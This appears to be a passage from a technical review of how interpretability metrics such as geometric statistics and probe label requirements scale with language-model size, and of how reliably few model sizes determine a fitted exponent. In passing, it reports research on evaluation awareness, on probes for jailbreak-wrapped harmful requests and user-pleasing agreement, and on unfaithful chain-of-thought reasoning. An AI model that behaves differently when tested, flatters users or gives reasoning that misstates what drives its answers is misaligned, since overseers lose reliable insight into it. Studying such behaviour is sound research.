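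Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared transformers with state-space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text. They measured RankMe, IsoScore (which equals 1 when a cloud of points uses every dimension equally) and the first component's share of the variance. They report that model size affects RankMe but leaves the other two largely unchanged. They base this on plotted curves from several model families and fit no formula.

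The pattern resembles the invented example above, in which the spectrum has the same shape at every width. In that example, RankMe grows 58-fold while the first component's share falls by less than half. The rise in RankMe is therefore weak evidence that larger models organise their activations differently.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain these results. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used about 500,000 token activations per model, and repeating the measurements for two 1.4-billion-parameter models on five different sets of text changed RankMe by only about 0.1%. State-space models had a clearly higher RankMe than transformers of the same size in all but the final layers.

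A higher RankMe did not mean that more information was available. The researchers trained probes for facts such as a person's occupation and restricted each probe to a few directions. Under the same restriction, probes on a transformer and on a state-space model were about equally accurate, even though the models differed in RankMe. Removing the highest-variance directions also reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both. A scaling law for rank would therefore not replace a scaling law for probe error.

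### Anisotropy in twelve small models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) provides the clearest numerical trend for anisotropy, across 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong computed a vector for each of 21 emotion words from short passages and, in each model, chose the layer where these vectors were most distinct. Anisotropy was measured at that layer as the mean cosine between activations for 20 neutral sentences. It tended to fall as parameter count increased (Spearman correlation −0.82) and as width increased (−0.88). Spearman correlations compare only rankings, so these values don't indicate the shape of the curve.

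The 12 models are six pairs, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In five of the pairs, the two versions have very similar geometry. With six independent models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither correlation does. The sixth pair is Gemma-3 1B, the smallest model and a clear outlier, with an anisotropy of 0.997 before instruction tuning and 0.982 after. The next-highest value is below 0.86. The only related models of different sizes are Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and between them anisotropy instead rises with size, from 0.627 to 0.680.

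The layers Jeong compared ranged from 25% to 58% of the way through the models, and their position depended more on model family than on size (the correlation with size was −0.48, p = 0.11). Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the first component's share peaks in the middle layers of text-generating transformers. If the mean cosine also changes with depth, part of Jeong's trend could come from comparing models at different depths.

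Jeong also found that the spread of the similarities between emotion vectors falls with model size (correlation −0.89), and concluded that larger models distinguish emotions better. But Jeong defines a high spread as a sign of better distinctions. By that definition, the trend implies that larger models distinguish emotions less well, so a geometric statistic can correlate strongly with size without having a settled meaning.

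### Power laws for feed-forward width

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) fits power laws against the width of the feed-forward layers, not against model size. A feed-forward layer expands each activation vector into a longer one, transforms it and compresses it again. Jha and Reagen fitted the entropy rank and participation ratio of the longer vector. They used LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, and trained eight versions of each, with the longer vector at one to eight times the normal width.

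| Model | Entropy-rank exponent | Variance explained | Participation-ratio exponent | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 76% | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 25% |
| 130 million | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 93% | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 68% |
| 250 million | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 86% | 0.41 ± 0.67 | 27% |

The entropy rank grows almost in proportion to width. The participation ratio has no reliable exponent, since two of the three confidence intervals include zero. In the 70-million-parameter series, the ratio is 11 at both the smallest width and six times that width, then jumps to 48 at seven times, a pattern that no power law describes.

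Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a layer mostly adds directions with little variance. Part of the difference between their two exponents would appear even if the shape of the spectrum did not change. In the example with λᵢ = 1/i, the slope is 0.62 to 0.65 for the entropy rank and 0.23 to 0.31 for the participation ratio. But the example does not fully account for their data, because their entropy-rank exponents are all above 0.65.

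They fitted all eight widths together, but their published values allow a forecasting test. A power law fitted to the four narrowest 130-million-parameter models predicts the entropy rank of the four widest to within 23%. With the same procedure, the error reaches 45% at 250 million parameters and 54% at 70 million. The law therefore describes the trend fairly well but doesn't reliably predict the entropy rank at any one width.

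The exponent also depends on the architecture. When Jha and Reagen moved a normalisation step to after each block, the entropy-rank exponent fell to 0.71 at 70 million parameters and 0.82 at 130 million. At 250 million, this change made training unstable in the wider versions, and nearly all the variance collapsed into one or two directions.

The same data make it possible to separate the effect of model size from that of width, because the 130- and 250-million-parameter models have the same eight feed-forward widths. The larger model's entropy rank is 16% higher on average, but it is higher at five widths and lower at three. In both models, the entropy rank of the widest layer is eight or nine times as high as that of the narrowest. Across this small range of model sizes, width therefore affects entropy rank far more than parameter count does.

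### Intrinsic dimension against size

The best evidence that intrinsic dimension changes with model size comes from image models. Yu and colleagues found that it fell as models grew, with a correlation of −0.76 between the estimated dimension and the logarithm of parameter count. The relationships they found between dimension and performance weakened as the neighbourhood size K increased. They did not fit a scaling law. Most of their models are from the ConvNeXt family, but its smallest versions were pretrained only on the smallest dataset and its largest only on a much bigger one. They also found that more data lowers the dimension, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of model size.

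Razzhigaev and colleagues compared two language models with 1.1 billion parameters each, Bloom-1.1B and TinyLlama-1.1B. TinyLlama had the higher intrinsic dimension, both at its peak and at the end of training, so parameter count alone does not determine the statistic. TinyLlama is also a third wider and was trained on about nine times as many tokens. They also found that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls during training, so two models can differ because one is further along in training.

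### Similarity between models

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that larger models come to resemble one another because they all approach the same statistical model of reality, an idea known as the Platonic representation hypothesis. Yu and colleagues' results fit this hypothesis. They measured similarity by how well a linear regression predicts one model's activations from another's, and found that similarity to the best-performing model rose with parameter count. However, the best-performing model is a large ConvNeXt, so other large ConvNeXt models may resemble it simply because they are built and trained in much the same way.

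How similar two models look depends on whether the measure compares small neighbourhoods or all the representations together. According to Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that vision and language models often converge locally while their overall structure still differs. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found a similar pattern in a transformer and a state-space model, whose activations were similar for texts about a single kind of fact but much less similar for general text. The two models also shared many of each token's ten nearest neighbours. These comparisons are between architectures, so they don't test whether similarity grows with size.

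In Jeong's study, size made little difference among the five families other than Gemma. For each pair of instruction-tuned models, Jeong correlated the patterns of similarity among the 21 emotion vectors. The average correlation was 0.825 when both models had fewer than 4 billion parameters and 0.838 when at least one was larger. Related training seemed to matter more, since the two Llama models had the highest correlation, at 0.919.

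Including Gemma-3 1B would create an upward trend. Its base version correlates at only 0.17 to 0.25 with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version. Jeong regards these values as unreliable because noise dominates cosine comparisons when almost all activations point the same way. An extreme value of one geometric statistic can therefore produce a misleading size trend in another.

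### The strength of the evidence

Of these statistics, only the entropy rank follows a fairly consistent power law with the width of feed-forward layers, in models of at most 250 million parameters. The participation ratio has no dependable exponent even in the same experiments. Extending the entropy rank's power law to model size would require assuming that width grows with size in a fixed way and that nothing else affects the spectrum.

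The rank correlation between model size and anisotropy, measured by the mean cosine, is based on six pairs of models and reverses in the only related pair. Intrinsic dimension correlates with size in image models but has no established trend in language models. RankMe rises with size, but it would also rise if the spectrum were fixed. IsoScore and the first component's share show little or no trend. The direction of the trend in similarity between models is still disputed, so fitting an exponent to it would be premature.

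## U-shaped, broken and reversing trends

A power law either always rises or always falls, and adding an irreducible error makes it level off but cannot reverse it. But some interpretability metrics change direction as models grow. For example, Manek's measure of evaluation awareness peaked at 3 billion parameters in Qwen2.5. A trend that falls and then rises is U-shaped, and one that rises and then falls is an inverted U. A broken trend changes slope at some size but may keep the same direction.

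### Why a metric can turn

The simplest cause is a pair of effects that pull in opposite directions. Larger models might represent a property more clearly, which lowers a probe's error. But their longer activation vectors also give the probe more weights to fit, which can raise the error when labels are scarce. Suppose that the combined error is

y = 0.20 N^(−0.5) + 0.02 N^(0.5).

| Model size N | Falling term | Rising term | Sum |
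|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.220 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.220 |

On log-log axes, a straight line through the first two sums predicts 0.07 at size 100, a third of the true value. A line fitted to all three sums is level, so a researcher using it would find no trend.

Measuring more sizes before the turn doesn't help much. At sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8, the sums are 0.220, 0.170, 0.140 and 0.127. A power law accounts for 96% of the variance in their logarithms and forecasts 0.06 at size 100. The slope flattens, but an irreducible error would cause that too. Fitting a power law plus a constant exactly to the first three sums gives a constant of 0.097. This curve misses the fourth sum by only 0.005 and forecasts 0.10 at size 100.

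A metric can also reverse direction because a new ability appears at some size. Two-choice questions that contain the word "not" are an example. If a model has probability q of picking the right answer to the question without the "not", and probability r of taking the "not" into account, its accuracy is rq + (1 − r)(1 − q). A small model that guesses has q = 0.5 and scores 0.50. A medium model with q = 0.9 and r = 0.1 scores 0.18, because it usually ignores the "not" and picks the answer that would be right without it. A large model with q = 0.95 and r = 0.9 scores 0.86. Accuracy is U-shaped even though both abilities improve with size. A truth probe could follow the same path if researchers trained it on plain statements and tested it on negated ones.

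The choice of layer can also produce a break in a trend. Acharya and colleagues probed for a word's last letter without worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy in the first quarter of the layers averaged 0.75 and did not vary with model size, while accuracy in later layers improved with size. Suppose that accuracy in the later layers is 0.65 at 1 billion parameters and rises by 0.15 per tenfold increase in size. The accuracy at each model's best layer then stays at 0.75 up to 4.6 billion parameters and rises after that, although neither group of layers has a break in its own trend.

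Probing every model at the same relative depth instead can also distort the trend, as it can with steering. Wu and Wei found that the last-token probe worked best 65% of the way through the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but 80% of the way through the largest one. Probing both at 65% would make the largest model look worse than it is.

Some reversals in a trend come from ignoring the sign of a difference. For the last-letter task, Acharya and colleagues compared the signal at the end of the question with the signal at the word's own tokens, both measured above the word-only baseline. The signal at the end of the question was weaker in Qwen3-0.6B (0.257 against 0.307) but stronger in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters (0.434 against 0.344). The difference rose by 0.091 per tenfold increase in model size. If they had reported only the absolute difference, the trend would have fallen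 to about zero and then risen, even though the signed difference rises throughout.

The probe itself can also cause a trend to reverse. In double descent, a model's test error falls, rises and falls again as the model grows, with the peak near the size at which it can just fit its training data. A linear probe fitted by least squares, with no penalty on large weights, has a similar peak in error when it has about as many weights as labels. The activation vectors of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model have 2,048 numbers, so an experiment with about 2,000 labels could produce a peak at that model size solely because of the number of labels. Wu and Wei's last-token probe penalizes large weights, which guards against this.

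### The smoothly broken power law

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can bend and turn. With one break it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁),

where x is model size or any other quantity that researchers scale up. Well below the break, the bracket is close to 1 and the formula is an ordinary power law plus a constant. Well above it, the bracket is close to (x/d₁)^(−c₁), which changes the exponent from c₀ to c₀ + c₁.

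The two-term sum above is an exact case of this formula, because 0.20 N^(−0.5) + 0.02 N^(0.5) equals 0.20 N^(−0.5) × (1 + N/10).

| Constant | What it sets | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | The level that a falling curve approaches at very large sizes | 0 |
| b | The height of the first segment | 0.20 |
| c₀ | The exponent of the first segment | 0.5 |
| c₁ | The change in exponent at the break | −1 |
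| d₁ | The size at which the break occurs | 10 |
| f₁ | How gradual the break is, with small values giving a sharp corner | 1 |

The exponent after the break is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is negative, so the curve starts to rise. If c₁ were −0.3, the exponent would be 0.2 and the curve would keep falling, but more slowly.

Each further break multiplies the formula by another bracket and adds three constants. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a shorter formula, which it also calls a broken power law, and fits training loss with a constant plus two power laws in compute. This version has five constants because the two exponents also determine how gradual the break is. A sum of two positive power laws can flatten or turn upwards on log-log axes, but it cannot get steeper as it falls.

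The one-break formula has six constants, so only data from seven or more model sizes can contradict it. Qwen2.5 has exactly seven. If a researcher leaves out the largest to test a forecast, only six points remain to fit the six constants. The other four families in Wu and Wei's main study have two to four sizes each, too few to test the formula.

Caballero and colleagues concede that, with enough segments, the broken law can fit any smooth curve, and they respond by testing its forecasts. They fitted it to the lower part of many published curves and compared its predictions for the upper part with those of four simpler formulas. The broken law was the most accurate on 69% of 72 image-classification curves and 75% of 20 language curves. No other formula was the most accurate on more than 14% of the curves in either group.

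Those 92 curves show performance against the amount of training data, which researchers can vary in many small steps. There is less evidence for model size. Caballero and colleagues fitted published results for the seven smaller sizes of GPT-3 and predicted the result for the largest. This worked on some tasks, but they report that many others vary too much between training runs and would need considerably more than seven points for a fit. They also fitted double descent in translation models of different widths, where one curve needed two breaks and therefore nine constants.

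Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding out the largest of the fitted points and seeing which number predicts them best. They also allow a researcher to discard points below a sharp break, choosing the cut-off in the same way. Both steps are reasonable with dozens of points, but with seven, each uses up data that the fit needs.

Even with perfect data, a sharp break doesn't show until the measurements almost reach it. In the example, changing f₁ from 1 to 0.1 sharpens the turn at size 10. At size 5, this reduces the curve's height above the first power law from 50% to 0.01%. Caballero and colleagues encountered this limit when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The error began to fall more steeply at about 415 training examples, but they could forecast the rest of the curve only when they included runs with at least 720. In a simulation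 without noise, they still needed points from 415 upwards.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for fitting scaling laws produce one best curve with no measure of uncertainty. This is a particular problem for broken laws, because two curves can fit the same few points equally well even if only one of them turns beyond the last measured size.

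### Label requirements in Qwen2.5

Wu and Wei's study also contains two reversals. They recorded how many labels the all-layer probe needs to reach a given error on the truth task. The table lists these numbers alongside the shape of each Qwen2.5 model and the last-token probe's halfway point from the label law.

| Model size (billions) | Layers | Vector length | Labels for error 0.20, all-layer probe | Labels for error 0.15, all-layer probe | Half-way point, last-token probe |
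|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 896 | 310,000 | Not reached | 1,788 |
| 1.5 | 28 | 1,536 | 11,000 | 200,000 | 395 |
| 3 | 36 | 2,048 | 3,100 | 8,500 | 127 |
| 7 | 28 | 3,584 | 6,200 | 16,000 | 99 |
| 14 | 48 | 5,120 | 2,100 | 3,700 | 65 |
| 32 | 64 | 5,120 | 4,700 | 6,800 | 63 |
| 72 | 80 | 8,192 | 480 | 790 | 15 |

The number of labels needed for an error of 0.20 falls about 650-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but it doubles between 3 and 7 billion parameters and more than doubles between 14 and 32 billion. Someone who tested only the four sizes from 3 to 32 billion would find a log-log slope of 0.04 and conclude that model size makes no difference.

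Two upward steps out of six could be chance if individual models usually lie far enough from the trend. The all-layer probe's half-way points rise at the same two steps, and their fitted slope is −0.51 with a standard error of 0.15. For these seven sizes, that standard error implies that a typical model lies above or below the line by a factor of about 1.9. With that much random scatter around a steadily falling line, about two of the six steps would go up by chance, so the upward steps alone are not evidence of a real cause. This calculation cannot rule one out, though, because the estimate of scatter includes the two unusual models.

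The probe's error with a million labels scatters much less, only about 10% per model, and the same calculation then gives an average of 0.7 upward steps. Wu and Wei report a negative exponent, −0.08, for one pair of neighbouring sizes, which their other figures show must be 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger model's error is about 7% higher.

A better test is whether a reversal recurs under other conditions. The one at 7 billion parameters recurs for harmful requests inside text designed to make a model comply. To reach an error of 0.20 on these requests, the 7-billion-parameter model needs 5,000 labels and the 3-billion-parameter model needs 3,800. For an error of 0.15, they need 61,000 and 23,000. This reversal is barely visible for agreement with a user's false claim (870 labels against 810) and absent for content-policy breaches and for harmful requests on their own. The reversal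 at 32 billion parameters appears only on the truth task, and only for the two easier error targets. To reach an error of 0.10, the 32-billion-parameter model needs 9,900 labels and the 14-billion-parameter model needs 17,000.

The 7-billion-parameter model may therefore be a real exception for this probe, while the 32-billion-parameter result looks more like a stray point. Neither is the start of a U-shape, because on the truth task the 14-billion-parameter model needs fewer labels than any smaller model, and the largest model needs the fewest.

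The models' layer counts and vector lengths suggest an explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model has only 28 layers, compared with 36 in the 3-billion-parameter model, so the all-layer probe has fewer layers to combine. The last-token probe uses one layer, so this should not affect it, and its half-way point does decrease from the 3-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model has the same vector length as the 14-billion-parameter model. If longer vectors are what reduce the need for labels, progress should stop between these two models, and the last-token probe's half-way point barely changes, from 65 to 63.

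But these are two different explanations for two points, both found after the results were known. If more layers help the all-layer probe, it should do better on the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 16 more layers than the 14-billion-parameter one. Wu and Wei also fitted probe error to parameter count and layer count together, across all families and tasks. More layers went with higher error at a given parameter count, which goes against the layer explanation.

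That analysis and their comparison of models with equal numbers of layers don't settle the matter either, because both concern the error with plentiful labels rather than the number of labels needed. A direct test would give the probe the same number of evenly spaced layers in every model. If the 7-billion-parameter model still needed twice as many labels as the 3-billion-parameter one, its missing layers could not be the reason.

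### RankMe during training

A reversal with much stronger support occurs during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured RankMe, the effective rank of the activations, at successive stages of pretraining. It used the last layer's activations at the final token of web texts. After a short warm-up, RankMe rose as the activations spread into more directions, then fell as the variance became concentrated in fewer of them. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout, so the reversal could not be seen in the loss curve.

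The same sequence appeared in the OLMo2 and Pythia families at several sizes, including models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. A second statistic, which measures how quickly the variances decline from one direction to the next, also reversed its trend. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model showed signs of another expansion and compression late in training, so the trend may reverse more than once.

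Other groups have since found the pattern with different methods. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that RankMe, measured across the layers of Pythia-1.4B, again rose and then fell during training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a sharp drop, a recovery and a late decline in a different measure of dimension, averaged over the second half of the same model's layers. Both studies used the same public training run, so they confirm that the reversal doesn't depend on one way of measuring it, but they aren't independent evidence that it would occur in other runs.

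*Logic Before Language* (2026) compared models trained on formal logical derivations before ordinary text with models that had other starting points. In these separately trained models, RankMe also rose and then fell in all three groups of layers examined, but the timing and size of the turn differed between groups. The models that started with logic had the lowest RankMe in the later phase, so the details of the trend depend on the training data as well as the layer.

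Some geometric statistics do not reverse. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that in Pythia-1.4B, IsoScore and the first component's share of the variance moved steadily towards their final values and had mostly settled after a quarter of training. A researcher who tracked only those two would have missed the reversal.

Although none of these curves has model size on its horizontal axis, they show how a trend across model sizes could reverse. If models of different sizes reach the turn at different points in training, their final checkpoints may fall on different sides of it. RankMe could then rise from one size to the next and fall at the size after that, even though every model goes through the same phases.

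### Earlier reports of inverse and U-shaped scaling

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for individual neurons that respond to particular features of a text, such as its language. They used sparse probes, which can read only a few neurons at a time, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but the trend varied by feature. Some features gained a dedicated neuron at a certain model size, others split into more specific features, and others stayed the same or varied without a pattern. Splitting could reverse a trend, because a single neuron might cover a whole feature in a smaller model but only part of it in a larger one. Later research has largely moved from single neurons to the latents of sparse autoencoders.

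The same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron, used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity, and scored how well the prediction matched. Scores fell as the model under study grew, largely because larger models have more neurons in later layers, where explanations were worse. They cautioned that the trend might mainly reflect the limits of their method. Huang, Geiger and colleagues later found that even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates. A falling score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the neurons are harder to understand.

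The best-documented reversals are in benchmark scores. A public competition that began in 2022 asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues described the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). One of their explanations was that some tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model, as in the questions with "not" above.

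Wei, Kim and colleagues had already tested the same 11 tasks on larger models, with up to 540 billion parameters and five times as much training compute. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, they reported that only four tasks still showed inverse scaling, while six had become U-shaped and one improved with size throughout. They suggested that medium-sized models are good enough to attempt the distracting task and large ones are good enough to ignore it. For the six U-shaped tasks, a curve fitted to the original models would have wrongly predicted that performance would keep falling as models grew.

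Researchers can also replicate a reversal and still disagree about what it means. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model's answer changed when it had to respond without first writing out its reasoning step by step. They treated frequent changes as a sign that the model relied on the written reasoning. This metric is based on the model's text, not its activations. Reliance was highest in a model with 13 billion parameters and lower in both smaller and larger ones.

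Bentham, Stringham and Marasović repeated the experiment in 2024 with three other model families and found the same pattern under some conditions. But small models tended to favour a particular answer letter whatever the question, so their answers often stayed the same with or without the reasoning. After a correction for this bias, the small models looked much less unfaithful. Accuracy also accounted for 74% of the variance in the corrected measure. The small models' low faithfulness scores may therefore reflect how they guess more than whether they use their reasoning.

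## What a few model sizes can determine

Most model families come in only a few sizes, often too few to distinguish a power law from a curve that levels off or reverses direction. Even when a power law is the right formula, its exponent can remain very uncertain. How much a few sizes can determine depends on the number of constants in the formula, the range of sizes and how far individual models deviate from the trend.

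### Constants and spare points

A formula with as many free constants as data points can usually fit every point exactly, so a close fit is evidence for the formula only when there are more points than constants.

| Formula | Constants | Spare points with 3 sizes | With 4 sizes | With 7 sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Power law with irreducible error | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
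| Broken power law, one break | 6 | None | None | 1 |
| Broken power law, two breaks | 9 | None | None | None |

A power law with an added irreducible error term can exactly fit almost any three values that only rise or only fall, provided its constants can be positive or negative. Three random numbers follow such a pattern a third of the time. A perfect fit to three model sizes therefore shows only that the metric moved in one direction.

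A single spare point is not much better. Suppose that a metric's logarithm varies randomly, with a normal distribution, regardless of model size. A straight line on log-log axes still accounts for at least 94% of the variance 16% of the time with three sizes, 3% of the time with four, and only 0.03% of the time with seven. Wu and Wei's size law for the truth task also accounts for 94% of the variance, and it is convincing because it does so on seven models.

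### The uncertainty of a fitted exponent

Let xᵢ be the base-10 logarithm of each model's size, x̄ their average, and s the typical distance of a model from the fitted line, also in log10 units. The standard error of the exponent is

SE = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Researchers estimate s from the fit by dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 2, where n is the number of sizes, and taking the square root. With few sizes this estimate is unreliable, so the 95% interval extends more than the usual two standard errors on each side. From Student's t distribution, the half-width is 12.7 standard errors with three sizes, 4.3 with four, 3.2 with five and 2.6 with seven.

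The table applies the formula to two sets of model sizes, assuming a scatter of s = 0.05, which puts a typical model about 12% above or below the line. Wu and Wei's published figures for the truth task imply a similar scatter of about 0.045.

| | Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) | Qwen2.5 (seven sizes, 0.5 to 72 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² | 0.73 | 1.87 |
| Standard error of the exponent | 0.068 | 0.027 |
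| Multiplier for a 95% interval | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| 95% interval | ±0.87 | ±0.07 |

Ali and colleagues used three Llama 2 sizes for their steering curve. With those sizes, a fitted exponent of 0.22 would be compatible with any value from −0.65 to 1.09. Doubling the model's size would raise the error by more than half if the exponent were −0.65, and cut it by more than half if it were 1.09.

The Llama 2 interval is 12.6 times as wide as the Qwen2.5 interval. The Qwen2.5 sizes are more spread out, which accounts for a factor of 1.7, and averaging over seven points instead of three accounts for another 1.5. The remaining factor of 4.9, the largest, comes from the multiplier, which is higher for Llama 2 because three points give a poor estimate of their own scatter. If a researcher already knew from other families that the scatter was 0.05, the Llama 2 interval would shrink to ±0.13, but this assumes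 that Llama 2 is as regular as those families.

A wide span of model sizes keeps the exponent's standard error low, but sizes in between are needed to measure the scatter and detect any bend. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models alone would give a standard error of 0.033, not much worse than the 0.027 from all seven. Their measured errors give an exponent of 0.23, close to the 0.216 from the full fit. But two points always lie exactly on a line, so nobody could tell from those two models alone how accurate the exponent was.

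The next table gives the half-width of the 95% interval for sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, again with a scatter of 0.05.

| Number of sizes | Largest is 10 times the smallest | Largest is 100 times the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Adding a fourth model size narrows the interval by two thirds, and widening the range of sizes from tenfold to a hundredfold halves it. All these figures assume that a power law is correct and that models scatter around it independently. They do not account for bias that grows with model size, such as bias from training the larger models differently.

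### The cost of a third constant

A standard way to choose between formulas with different numbers of constants is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. It adds a penalty for each constant to a measure of misfit, and researchers choose the formula with the lowest total. The version for small samples is

AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1),

where RSS is the sum of squared deviations and k is the number of fitted quantities. A power law has k = 3, because the scatter counts as well as A and α. On four sizes n − k − 1 is zero, so the last term divides by zero and the criterion is undefined. With an irreducible error k is 4, and the criterion needs at least six sizes.

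The uncorrected AIC, which leaves out the last term, does not solve the problem. With four model sizes, it favours adding a third constant if that removes more than 39% of the sum of squared deviations. If the true law is a pure power law, an unnecessary third constant still removes about half of that sum on average. In that case, a rough calculation that treats the constant as a linear term gives a 57% chance that the AIC picks the wrong formula, or about 28% if the constant has to be positive.

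The corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) can be computed with seven model sizes, but its penalty is 14 for a power law and 28 for a power law with an irreducible error term. Adding the term therefore lowers AICc only if it reduces the sum of squared residuals by more than 86%. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence that no irreducible error exists.

The choice matters because formulas that give similar values at the measured sizes can give different values beyond them. The table compares two invented error curves, one with an irreducible error of 0.06.

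| Model size (billions) | 0.15 N^(−0.22) | 0.06 + 0.093 N^(−0.47) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| 2.15 | 0.127 | 0.125 |
| 4.64 | 0.107 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| 100 (forecast) | 0.054 | 0.071 |

The curves stay within about 2% of each other at the four measured sizes, so a scatter of 12% would hide the difference. They differ more in the model size they predict is needed to reach a given error. For an error of 0.07, the first curve gives 32 billion parameters and the second 115 billion.

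Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in scaling laws for training loss. They searched for every power law with an irreducible error term that fit a synthetic dataset to within 1% of the best possible fit. When extrapolated to 300 times the measured range, two of these laws differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

They also fitted a five-constant formula in size and data to four real datasets, then looked for other sets of constants that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's. The forecasts of the computation needed again differed, by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from imperfect optimisation, because the standard procedure's misfit was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Compute ratios are also large when a curve is nearly flat, since a small difference in loss then corresponds to a large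 difference in compute. But their advice to report the range of forecasts from all the near-best fits applies equally to probes, and it is easy to follow when the formula has only two or three constants.

### Fits to parts of the Qwen2.5 family

Wu and Wei tested how much the exponent depends on which model sizes are available. They took every set of two or more consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes, 21 in all, and fitted each as if it were a complete family. The table gives the lowest and highest exponents for the truth task.

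| Sizes in the run | Number of runs | Largest size divided by smallest | Exponent, all-layer probe | Exponent, last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.9 to 3.1 | −0.08 to 0.57 | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.3 to 6.2 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| 4 | 4 | 9.5 to 15.4 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 21 to 30 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| 6 | 2 | 47 to 66 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.26 to 0.27 |
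| 7 | 1 | 147 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Two neighbouring sizes can't establish the direction of the trend, and ordinary scatter is enough to explain why. With s = 0.05, the standard error for two neighbours is between 0.14 and 0.25, so exponents from −0.08 to 0.57 are unsurprising when the true value is about 0.22. With three sizes the fitted exponent is always positive, but its range still makes a large practical difference. A model ten times larger would have 79% of the error at the lowest three-size exponent and 52% at the highest.

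Wu and Wei conclude that the exponent stabilizes once the sizes span a factor of about ten, which in Qwen2.5 takes four sizes. This is a reasonable minimum, but the table makes the exponent look more stable than it is. The longer runs are fewer and share most of their models, so their exponents would be close together even if each were quite uncertain. The number of sizes also grows with the span, so the test cannot separate their effects. By the standard-error formula, the exponent from a four-size run has a standard error of about 0.06, and exponents from four independent families could easily differ by more than those from the four runs do.

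This affects comparisons between families. Wu and Wei note that the all-layer exponents for Ministral-3 (0.104) and OLMo-3 (0.174) are within the range of exponents for Qwen2.5 runs of similar span, so their differences from Qwen2.5 may not be real. The exponents for Gemma-4 (0.335) and Qwen3.5 (0.405) are above that range. If all the families have a scatter of 0.05 and evenly spaced sizes, Qwen3.5 differs from Qwen2.5 by nearly three standard errors, but Gemma-4 differs by only about 1.3. The evidence for a different exponent is therefore fairly good for Qwen3.5 but weak for Gemma-4.

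The constant B in the label law is easier to determine, because each model contributes measurements at ten different numbers of labels. In every run of four or more sizes, the all-layer probe's B was within 16% of its value for the full family. Qwen3.5, Gemma-4 and Ministral-3 all have a lower B than any of the 21 runs. At 8 billion parameters, the half-way point under the fitted laws is about 1,200 labels for Qwen2.5 and 140 for Qwen3.5. A few sizes can therefore establish that one family needs far fewer labels than another, even if its exponent remains uncertain.

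### Intervals from seeds and intervals from models

Wu and Wei give a 90% interval of 0.205 to 0.225 for the Qwen2.5 exponent on the truth task, which they calculated with a bootstrap. For each model and number of labels, they drew three results at random from the three seeds, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They then refitted the law to these averages. They did this 200 times and took the middle 90% of the exponents.

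Every refit used the same seven models, so the seed interval describes how much the exponent would vary if someone retrained the probes on those models, not how much it would vary with seven other models from the same trend. Estimating the latter from the scatter around the line gives a 90% interval of about 0.17 to 0.27, which is five times as wide. The paper's partial fits also show that the exponent depends on which models are included. It is 0.201 without the smallest model and 0.205 without the largest, both at or below the lower end of the seed interval.

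The mismatch is greater where probes vary little from seed to seed. For harmful requests alone, the seed interval is 0.409 to 0.415, but a scatter of 0.05 between models would give an interval of about ±0.05. For the truth task, OLMo-3 has a seed interval of 0.132 to 0.219, but scatter between models can't be estimated from only two sizes. If its models scatter as much as those in Qwen2.5, a 95% interval would be about 0.17 ± 0.22, which includes zero.

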